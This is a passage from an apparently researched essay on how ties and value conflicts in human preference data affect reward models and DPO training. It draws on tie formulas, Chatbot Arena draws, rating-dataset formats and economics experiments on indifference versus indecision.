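Giving the pair its own tie parameter, ν, doesn't solve the problem. Davidson's formula would then use the ties only to estimate ν, so the blunt answer's lead would be 0.51, the same as if the ties had been discarded. The developer would have a record that the case is hard, but the language model would learn nothing from it because reinforcement learning uses only the scores.

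### What the tie formulas change

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that forced choice distorts reward models. They assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper formula and pick at random when they would rather declare a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices underestimates the gap between answers. When the formula's tie parameter ν is 3, for example, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77, because random picks give the weaker answer some wins that would otherwise have been ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer has the same effect.

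A proposed correction for datasets without ties raised a very small model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 53% to 60%. In a test with a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

They also wanted to train on real ties but couldn't find a suitable human dataset, so they asked two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, about four times as many. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so neither model could label a pair as hard to compare.

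Chen and colleagues build both tie formulas into DPO by applying them to DPO's implied scores. They still calculate the loss from the probability of the recorded result, which can now be a tie.

The next table shows how strongly a tied pair pushes the model toward A or B. A positive number means training makes A more likely relative to B, and a negative number means the opposite. The second column shows ordinary DPO when the dataset records the tie as a win for A.

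| A's current lead | Recorded as a win for A | Half-win label | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

Ordinary DPO always pushes towards the recorded winner. The other three methods pull the gap back to zero, differing only in how strongly. With these methods, a tie over the manuscript has no effect at the start of training, because the gap is already zero. If the model then learns from other comparisons to favour kindness, the tie pulls it back towards the reference model's odds.

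Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they treated the pair that a DPO model scored most closely as the tie. They then measured how well each trained model did the task and its KL divergence from the reference model, which is a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ.

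Ordinary DPO did worse when the researchers added tied pairs and recorded the slightly better version as the winner, though it also stayed closer to the reference model. With either tie formula, models trained with the added ties did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model, as developers want. But the ties didn't improve the best performance, and no human had declared any of the pairs a tie.

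The models trained without ties also developed strong preferences between tied answers. On new tied pairs with τ at 0.1, the implied score gaps of ordinary DPO averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13. For a gap of 13, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of almost 1 that the higher-scoring answer is better. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper formula reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The resulting model identified 72% of the tied pairs, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained without ties, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. If this carries over to chatbots, a developer who discards ties may get a model with a strong but arbitrary preference about the manuscript.

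Reward models trained on human judgements also tend to score one answer above the other when raters see a tie, though by less than when raters agree on a winner. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined comparisons that most raters had declared a tie. Skywork, a large reward model, gave its higher-scored answer an average win probability of 76% on these, compared with 84% where raters agreed on a winner. Because the measure always uses the higher-scored answer, it can't fall below 50%, and any random error raises it. Even so, 76% is much closer to the figure for clear preferences than to an even split.

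In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also combined DPO with the Rao–Kupper formula. They trained two language models on sets of 20,000 comparisons with varying shares of ties. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, tie formula | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, tie formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
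| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The tie formula came out ahead in every row, but its biggest advantage was for Mistral with no ties in the data, so information from ties can't explain that advantage. The formula also requires a larger gap before it counts a win as likely, and this margin may be the explanation. Adding ties changed the formula's results very little, except at 30%, where Mistral got worse.

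GPT-4 had rated each answer on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it expressed uncertainty, and Guo and colleagues called two answers tied if their weighted totals were equal. A more honest but less helpful answer could therefore tie with a less honest but more helpful one. The dataset may contain conflicts much like the one over the manuscript, but training treats the two answers in every tie as equal.

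### Ties that no rater reported

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) describes a method that doesn't need raters to report ties. It treats every recorded preference as possibly correct, reversed or tied. During training, the method checks whether the model's implied scores for the two responses agree with the rater's preference. If they agree strongly, it trains mostly on the recorded preference, and if they disagree strongly, mostly on the opposite one. If the gap between the scores is close to average, it gives more weight to a third loss that keeps the gap small.

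Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, while the next best method did so in 55.5%. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with equally scored ones, the method's win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose to 68.5%. The tie component contributed little in normal training. Removing it from a small model reduced the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversal component reduced it to 51.6%.

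These results for training on unreliable data are stronger than those in the 2024 papers, but they don't show that the older tie formulas are obsolete, because Cho and colleagues didn't compare their method with those formulas. Their method also defines a tie more narrowly. A pair counts as tied if both answers are good, both are bad, or the model has too little evidence to rank one above the other. On human comparisons, the average weight on a tie rose in the right order, but only slightly, from 0.081 when raters agreed to 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most of them had declared a tie.

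The method could also work against a rater's considered choice. Suppose a rater is torn over the manuscript but picks the blunt answer, and the model has already learned from other comparisons to favour kind ones. The method may treat the pick as a mistake and train the model towards the kind answer. This makes sense if the rater clicked the wrong button, but not if the rater weighed both values and chose honesty.

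### Several rankings in one model

If training on scores left a language model with a single ranking of options, its choices should be consistent apart from random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open models. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, with different wordings and in both orders.

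If a model's choices come from a single ranking with ordinary noise, and it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than chance could explain in nearly every case, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

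They then fitted a model in which each choice starts with a random draw from up to five rankings. The drawn ranking determines the odds through a Bradley–Terry formula with some extra noise. To check that the additional rankings weren't just fitting chance patterns, the researchers predicted choices between pairs they had left out. The mixture of rankings did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

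Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the many people who wrote the training text and the many raters who gave feedback. They don't test this, and their results show that several rankings can arise without any conflict of values. Four of the seven models needed more than one ranking for city populations, which are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for populations but only 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. The 4.9 is uncertain because the fitting method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings, but the comparison gives no sign that moral disagreement is the main cause.

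Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could also look like a mixture of rankings. Even if some of the rankings did come from raters, they could reflect disagreement between people who each found the choice easy. In the human answers to the moral dilemmas, a ranking that protected children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of choices, and one that protected doctors and executives accounted for 26%. Those answers came from many people, so the mixture doesn't show that any one of them was torn.

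Researchers could test whether raters' conflicts contribute by training two copies of the same model, one on the forced choices of torn raters and the other on the same number of choices by raters who were sure. The comparisons would otherwise be identical. If the first copy then needed more rankings than the second on moral questions but not on city populations, that would be evidence that the conflict had carried over to the model.

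## What ties in AI rating data record

Training can preserve a rater's conflict only if the data record it, which depends on the answers raters may give. Chatbot Arena gives unsure voters "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, and they can also keep chatting until one chatbot wins (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In Search Arena, a version for chatbots that search the web, voters can call a tie between two good answers or between two bad ones (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, 2025).

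Datasets of judgements by recruited raters use other formats. Zhang and colleagues examined two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters judge each pair, and each rater marks one answer as significantly or slightly better, or marks a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and researchers subtract one answer's score from the other's to get the preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Its raters choose between three strengths of preference for either answer or mark "neither response is valid".

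| Dataset | Possible answers | What a torn rater would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | A, B, tie, both are bad | Call it a tie or keep chatting |
| Search Arena | A, B, both good, both bad | Choose "both good" |
| MultiPref | Either answer significantly or slightly better, or a tie | Call it a tie or report a slight preference |
| HelpSteer2 | A score from 1 to 5 for each answer | Give both the same score |
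| HelpSteer3-Preference | Either answer slightly better, better or much better, or neither valid | Report a slight preference |

The last column is a guess based on the wording and guidelines, because these sources don't observe torn raters directly.

In Chatbot Arena, a longer conversation can change what the vote is about. If the manuscript's author asks both chatbots for revision tips, the author may vote for the one with better tips, and the vote won't record the conflict between honesty and kindness. A torn voter might also choose "both are bad" if the blunt answer seems cruel and the kind one dishonest. Search Arena's "both good" is more precise, but a voter who sees no difference between "begin" and "start" could also choose it.

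A slight preference in MultiPref can mean that the answers barely differ, or that the rater had strong reasons on both sides and leaned slightly one way. HelpSteer2's raters score each answer separately, so they can tie two answers without meaning to. A rater who thinks one answer is worth 3.6 and the other 4.4 gives both a 4. The scores still show whether the rater thought both answers were good or both were bad.

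HelpSteer3-Preference has no tie option. Under its guidelines, raters who consider two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. For the manuscript, the shorter answer is probably the kind answer, because it leaves out the faults. If every torn rater follows this rule, they will all lean the same way, and collecting more ratings won't cancel the error. But correctness and completeness come before length in the guidelines, so some torn raters may pick the blunt answer because it is more complete. The option "Neither response is valid" doesn't help them, because it is only for pairs with egregious problems, and Wang and colleagues remove any sample in which even one rater chose it.

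Raters must justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. They could mention a conflict in the justification, but the guidelines tell them to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that" and to open by stating which response is better. They also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would probably never compare responses to a patient's question about a diagnosis.

Some samples still get an overall score of zero, which the dataset presents as "A = B". Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most and round their average. Two slight preferences for A and one for B therefore give zero, although no rater called the answers equal. The researchers leave these samples out of reward model training. They also drop samples where the three closest ratings still differ by more than two points, reasoning that the task may be too subjective or that raters may have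 missed something important.

None of these five datasets includes a question asking raters why they chose a tie. Christiano and colleagues came closer in 2017 by letting contractors distinguish "equally good" from "can't compare", but they discarded the "can't compare" responses.

### Draws in Chatbot Arena

When raters don't give reasons for a tie, researchers have to infer what it means from the questions and answers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes from three datasets covering text chat, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties.

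Chatbot rankings often borrow their methods from chess, where a draw suggests that the players are about equally strong. Under Elo, the best-known system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76% on average. A draw counts as 50%, so the favourite loses about a third as many points as it would by losing. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France and the rater calls it a tie, the higher-rated one loses points.

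Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings should be updated after draws. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted draws but skipped the updates after them. This improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, by roughly 1–3% in relative terms. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

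They then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the questions in 3,000 text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of votes are normally draws, about 48% would be draws for the easiest questions. Most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity made no clear difference, but voters were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective questions.

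How close two chatbots were in the ratings had little effect on how often they tied. Ties were less common only among the most unequal tenth of pairs, and then by just 4% to 11%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* did find more ties between closely matched chatbots, so closeness may have some effect, but on this evidence the effect is small.

Easy questions that both chatbots answer well explain these results much better than value conflict does. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, when they should have produced more if conflict caused most draws. Subjectivity is a rough stand-in for value conflict, though, because a request for a poem is subjective but doesn't set honesty against kindness. Arena voters also judge answers to their own questions, so they may be torn less often than raters who must guess what a stranger needs.

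A minority of draws could still come from value conflict without noticeably changing these averages. Suppose 5% of questions involve a value conflict, and voters call a draw on 60% of those and 34% of the rest. About 35% of all votes would then be draws, and roughly one in 12 of those draws would come from a conflict.

Tang and colleagues recommend reconsidering what draws mean in ranking systems. A draw on an easy question correctly records that the two answers are equally good, even though it is misleading about the two chatbots' abilities. The result therefore doesn't imply that developers should drop ties when they train reward models.

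Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list the facts that a good answer to each Search Arena question should contain, about 12 or 13 per question, and scored each answer by how many it covered. When voters called a tie between two good answers, the differences in score clustered around zero. This also suggests that many ties occur because the answers are similar.

But many tied answers did differ. The researchers counted two scores as level if they were within 0.07 of each other, which is a little less than one fact. They chose this cutoff because it split the human ties most evenly into three groups: A ahead, B ahead and level. So in roughly two thirds of ties, one answer covered noticeably more of the facts. The voters may have missed the difference, not cared about it, or weighed the missing facts against something else, such as clarity. Only the last is a conflict, and we can't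 tell from the votes how common it was.

### What raters disagree about

MultiPref has four judgements of every pair, so it can show how often raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

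The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, and three of them labelled another 50 from each to check whether they agreed. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
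| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Only refusals clearly concern values. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer says there are none while the other lists some. The four refusal rows probably overlap, since two describe the reason for refusing and two describe the form the refusal takes. If they do, values are involved in 16% to 25% of MultiPref's disagreements, or 6% to 10% of all its pairs. If none of them overlap, the share of disagreements could be as high as 41%. In HelpSteer2 the share involving values is close to zero, because the 4% of disagreements that involve refusals seem to be about what the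 model can do.

The gap between the datasets probably comes from their prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, so it contains more that a model might refuse. The share of value disagreements in rating data therefore depends heavily on which prompts developers choose.

These estimates may be too low. In the manuscript example, the blunt answer is also longer than the kind one, so a researcher could easily attribute a disagreement about honesty to length. On the other hand, raters can disagree about a pair of answers without any of them feeling torn.

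AI judges seem to handle agreed ties and divided pairs differently. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs. It picked a winner in 73% of pairs where human raters agreed on one, 74% of pairs where they were divided, and 43% of pairs where most of them had marked a tie. If a developer used such a judge to label data, its ties would mostly mark pairs that people also see as equal, and pairs that divide people would look like clear preferences. Where raters disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge picked the complying answer 68% of the time and called a tie 13% of the time.

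### Conflicts between principles

A more direct way to find value conflicts is to check whether a set of principles disagrees about a pair of answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, did this with 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For every pair, GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured, if either. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

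- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other
- conflict, where at least two principles favour different answers
- indifference, where no principle favours either answer

The method would class the manuscript pair as a conflict if the list included honesty and kindness, and the synonym pair as indifference. It therefore distinguishes two cases that a tie label does not, but it relies only on the text of the answers and not on raters' accounts of what they thought.

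In two safety datasets, 15% to 20% of pairs involved a conflict. The earlier calculation about refusals assumed a similar rate, one in five, but the measured rate could be too high or too low. A pair counts as a conflict even if only one principle favours one answer and ten favour the other, though few raters would find that choice hard. The list of 21 principles may also omit values that a rater is weighing, so some conflicts could go uncounted. Ordinary requests for recipes or code would probably produce fewer conflicts than these datasets.

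Human raters did not favor any principle every time it conflicted with another. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, they most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and rarely put helpfulness first. As with other forced choices, these results can't show whether individual raters were torn.

Where there was a consensus among the principles, human raters also went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may be, but a rater could also care about something the principles don't cover, or GPT-4o could have misjudged what a principle favours. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-4o had also judged which response each principle favoured.

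Buyl and colleagues note that few human preference datasets let raters report indifference, because an indifference label seems to provide no useful information about the pair. The label is almost useless for a reward model that gives each answer one score, but it would help a developer who wants to know where principles conflict to rule out pairs with no meaningful difference, like "begin" and "start".

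### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no opinion to record, contrary to the assumption so far. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

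The paper places ratings on a scale from no signal to strong signal and proposes four tests of consistency: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing ratings of different items that involve the same value. A rater who changes their answer to a repeated question may have no opinion, while one who changes it after a rewording may be forming an opinion on the spot.

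Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical answers scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Exclude or give less weight | 57% |
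| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen raters | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Use for training | 2% |

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain it. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the rater had in mind.

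A rater torn over the manuscript would probably fall into the second group. The group's label only partly fits this rater, who may have cared about both honesty and kindness for years and be unsure only how to balance them here.

The percentages are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because the researchers included only inconsistent ratings. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving subjective questions, values or creative tasks. This pattern is partly a result of their sorting rules, which took content into account.

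The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

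Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others makes the combined judgement stricter as well as less noisy.

This result has two problems. In a simulation described in an appendix, 17 prompts changed when all five raters on a panel came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. If there were 150 prompts, the two counts together would be about 18.6%, and removing inconsistent raters alone would have changed only about 11%.

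The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. For this analysis, the researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the person had rated. They didn't use repeated or reworded questions. A rater who gives a low harm rating to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high one to a request for instructions will look inconsistent, though both ratings are sensible, while a rater who marks everything about self-harm as extremely harmful will look consistent. The measure may therefore favour raters who judge by topic over those who read each prompt closely, which could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

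Even a better filter could wrongly remove raters who found the value conflicts hard. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people were almost perfectly stable on easy pairs but wavered on controversial ones. A developer who excludes raters for changing their minds, without checking on which questions, would lose some of the people who found the choices difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, and they treat it as varying with the topic.

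They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items as a basic check, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge that repetition alone can't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one who forms an opinion on the spot, since both may give a different answer the second time.

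## Tests that tell a value conflict from indifference

Asking a rater the same question twice can't show whether they are torn, but it reveals more than a single answer does. Saravanan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish raters split into two camps from a group of torn raters. They also worked out exactly what a developer learns from each richer format.

The tests use three numbers to describe a group's response to a pair of answers, A and B. A preference for A counts as +1, a preference for B as −1, and any other response, such as a tie or a refusal, as 0.

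- The average direction, μ, is the average of these codes. It equals the share of responses favouring A minus the share favouring B.
- Lasting disagreement, τ, measures how much raters differ from one another in a stable way. If you asked each rater many times and averaged each person's codes, τ would be the variance of those personal averages.
- The non-binary share, α, is the share of responses coded 0.

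In the model, a rater whose real response is 0 tosses a fair coin under forced choice, so the chance of an A is (1 + μ)/2. This formula doesn't include τ or α, so forced choices reveal only the average direction, μ. The values of τ and α can be anything that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 50/50 split, μ is 0, so τ and α can be any two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. Both are 0 if the raters are all willing to choose and do so at random. If the raters form two equal, fixed camps, τ is 1, and if they would all have declined, α is 1. The developer also sees a 50/50 split if 40% of raters form two equal camps and the other 60% would have declined, which makes τ 0.4 and α 0.6.

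### What repeats and refusals add

Two answers from different raters can differ because the raters have different views or because one of them is wavering. Two answers from the same rater can differ only because of wavering. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore leaves the lasting disagreement:

τ = 2 × (how often different raters disagree − how often a rater disagrees with themselves)

Suppose different raters disagree about a pair 50% of the time, and a rater asked twice changes their answer 10% of the time. Then τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, close to the value of 1 for two fixed camps. If raters disagreed with themselves as often as with each other, τ would be 0.

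A τ of 0.8 can still arise in several ways. Perhaps 80% of the raters belong to fixed camps and the other 20% pick at random, so half of those, or 10% of all raters, switch. Or perhaps every rater has a favourite and picks it about 95% of the time, in which case about 10% also switch. If raters could decline to choose, a fifth of the first group might do so, and perhaps nobody in the second would.

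The inequality for τ still limits the share of non-binary responses to twice the switching rate, because raters who toss a coin switch half the time. If raters switch 10% of the time, for example, at most 20% of responses can be non-binary. In the kidney pair where votes split 53% to 47%, people switched answers about 20% of the time, so τ is about 0.6 and at most 40% of the responses could have come from people who would rather not have chosen.

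Letting raters decline measures α directly, because α is the share who decline. This format doesn't measure τ, because the raters who do choose could belong to stable camps or be picking at random. A developer who uses both formats can estimate all three numbers.

However, each estimate applies to a single pair of answers, so it needs many raters for that pair. If 30% of raters would decline, an estimate from 32 raters has a standard error of 8 percentage points, but MultiPref has only four raters per pair. A developer could pool all the pairs that set honesty against kindness, but would then learn the average for that kind of pair, not which pairs are hard.

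### When forced raters don't toss a fair coin

Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it is the most favourable case for forced-choice data. If reluctant raters lean towards one answer, forced choices may not even show which answer more raters prefer. Among 100 raters, a 70/30 split in favour of A could come from 10 who prefer A, 30 who prefer B, and 60 who would rather not choose but all pick A under pressure.

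Leanings this strong may be realistic. McElfresh and colleagues found that offering a coin flip made the biggest difference in one kidney question. If the groups with and without the coin option were otherwise alike, the people who flipped would have had to pick the favourite about 97% of the time under forced choice. People who lean this heavily would rarely switch when asked again, so the ceiling in the previous calculation would be too low, and a repeated question would make reluctant raters look firm.

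### Why one "neither" button is not enough

An appendix to the same paper splits the 0 response into ties and incomparability. If raters have a single "neither" button and 40% press it, those raters might all think the answers are equal, all find them incomparable, or be any mixture of the two. More data from the same button can't narrow this down. Separate buttons for the two responses let us measure each share directly, if raters press the one that matches their view, as the proof assumes.

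Repeating a question that has a "neither" button lets a developer check whether raters' reluctance to choose is stable. Suppose 30% of raters press the button each time. If they are always the same people, 30% will press it twice. If every rater independently has a 30% chance of pressing it each time, only 9% will press it twice. This test can't tell indifference from conflict, since a rater could be stably indifferent between "begin" and "start".

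Researchers who study indecision can also treat value conflict and indifference as the same thing. In the basic notation of McElfresh and colleagues, a person with consistent preferences who is indecisive between two patients gives them equal utility.

### Paying to postpone a choice

Economists have tried to separate indifference from indecision by testing whether people will pay to postpone a choice. Someone who thinks two options are equally good has no reason to pay, but someone who is torn between them might.

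Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a risky lottery and a sure sum of money. People could commit to either one and get a slightly larger prize, or wait a week and then choose between the original two. This applies the small-improvement argument to actual choices, since an indifferent person should commit and take the larger prize. Danan and Ziegelmeyer treated people who preferred to wait as unable to rank the options, and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete.

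But people with complete preferences may also pay to wait if they expect to learn something. In a week they may know whether they need the cash. The result therefore depends on assuming that people postponed because they couldn't rank the options now, not because they expected to rank them better later.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments with five headsets that had similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. Participants saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every set, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly drawn set, and one in four won the headset they had chosen. A winner who had deferred on that set paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.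 A winner who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

The analysis covers 282 people, 154 of whom could defer. Of these, 35% deferred at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half of the sets. A deferral cost money only if the person won and the draw picked that set, so on average each deferral cost less than a penny. An indifferent person should still choose, since choosing is free, but few people would notice a saving that small.

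The first experiment also included five sets with only one headset. Conflict between headsets can't explain a deferral on these sets, because the person would have to take the same headset later and might pay £1 for the delay. Yet 58 of the 147 people who could defer (39%) did so on at least one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people because their other deferrals were hard to interpret, and they acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

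People who could defer chose more consistently, and 71% of them never reversed a choice, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. A reversal means picking one headset over another in one set and doing the opposite in a different set. In their *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) put back the people who had deferred on single headsets or chosen almost at random, and the figures were then 72% and 56%.

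Most of this gap may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the success rate of simulated people who choose at random from the same sets, which shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

A questionnaire gives better evidence that conflict played a part. At the end of the session, participants rated statements such as "I delay deciding". Among those who had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third never reversed a choice, compared with 70% of the most decisive third. Among those who could defer, 78% of the most indecisive third and 72% of the most decisive third never did. Forced choice seems to make indecisive people look inconsistent. However, people who had just struggled with 26 sets of headsets may also have rated themselves as more indecisive.

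### Choosing both options

People in these experiments could show indecision by deferring, but they had no good way to show indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, added one by letting people choose several options at once. The 273 participants in the analysis saw 50 sets of two to four gift-card bundles, each bundle worth £20. One set was later drawn for payment. Participants who had chosen every bundle in that set received one at random. Those who had chosen only some picked one of those at the end, or paid £1.20 to switch to one they had left out. About half of the participants could also pay 30p to defer.

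Someone who thinks two bundles are equally good loses nothing by choosing both and letting chance decide between them, while someone who can't rank them can defer the choice. The table shows the responses to sets of two bundles, with average response times.

| Response to two bundles | Group that could defer | Group that couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one | 74.5% (6.0 seconds) | 83.8% (5.8 seconds) |
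| Chose both | 13.5% (7.9 seconds) | 16.2% (7.6 seconds) |
| Deferred | 12.0% (6.2 seconds) | not available |

Indifference and deferral were about equally common when people could express both. When they couldn't defer, the share choosing one bundle was 9 points higher and the share choosing both was 3 points higher. The groups contained different people, so these differences are approximate, but they suggest that about three quarters of the would-be deferrals became apparent preferences and a quarter became apparent ties. If raters behave the same way, an interface that offers only A, B and "tie" will record most torn responses as preferences, and studying only the ties will miss them.

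Gerasimou then searched for a stable set of preferences that could explain each person's choices with at most 10 exceptions out of 50. Complete preferences fitted best for 97 people and incomplete ones for 57, while neither kind fitted the other 119 within that limit. Of the 57 people with incomplete preferences, 36 seemed indifferent between some bundles and unable to rank others. Indifference and an inability to rank options can therefore occur in the same person, and a suitable design can detect both.

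The count of 57 may be too high. There are about 209,500 ways to order six bundles if some may be left unranked, and only 4,683 if all must be ranked or equal, so incomplete preferences have many more chances to fit someone's choices by chance. Every deferral also counts against complete preferences, even if the person was only tired. A 2022 revision of the paper reports only the group that couldn't defer.

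Of the people no model fitted, 21 appeared to take bundles near the top of the list, as people do when they stop at the first acceptable option. Another 7 chose all the bundles so often that they may have liked leaving the outcome to chance. Either habit could mislead a developer, because a rater who stops reading early records a preference without comparing the answers, and one who likes random outcomes records a tie without judging the answers equal.

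### Repeating choices over many rounds

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each person saw 15 sets of lotteries five times, for 75 decisions in all. They could defer a decision, but this cost them 50p or 50 cents if that decision was later drawn for payment.

Dohmen and Gerasimou asked whether reversals between rounds could come from indifference. On this reading, a person who picks one lottery in the first round and another in the second is happy with either. All 75 decisions then fitted a single ranking for 26% of people, compared with 11% when ties weren't allowed. A torn person who has to choose would also reverse, so reversals in forced choices aren't safe evidence of indifference. They are safer evidence here, because people who couldn't rank the lotteries could defer the choice. Even so, Dohmen and Gerasimou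 quote a 1959 warning from Davidson and Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference appear everywhere.

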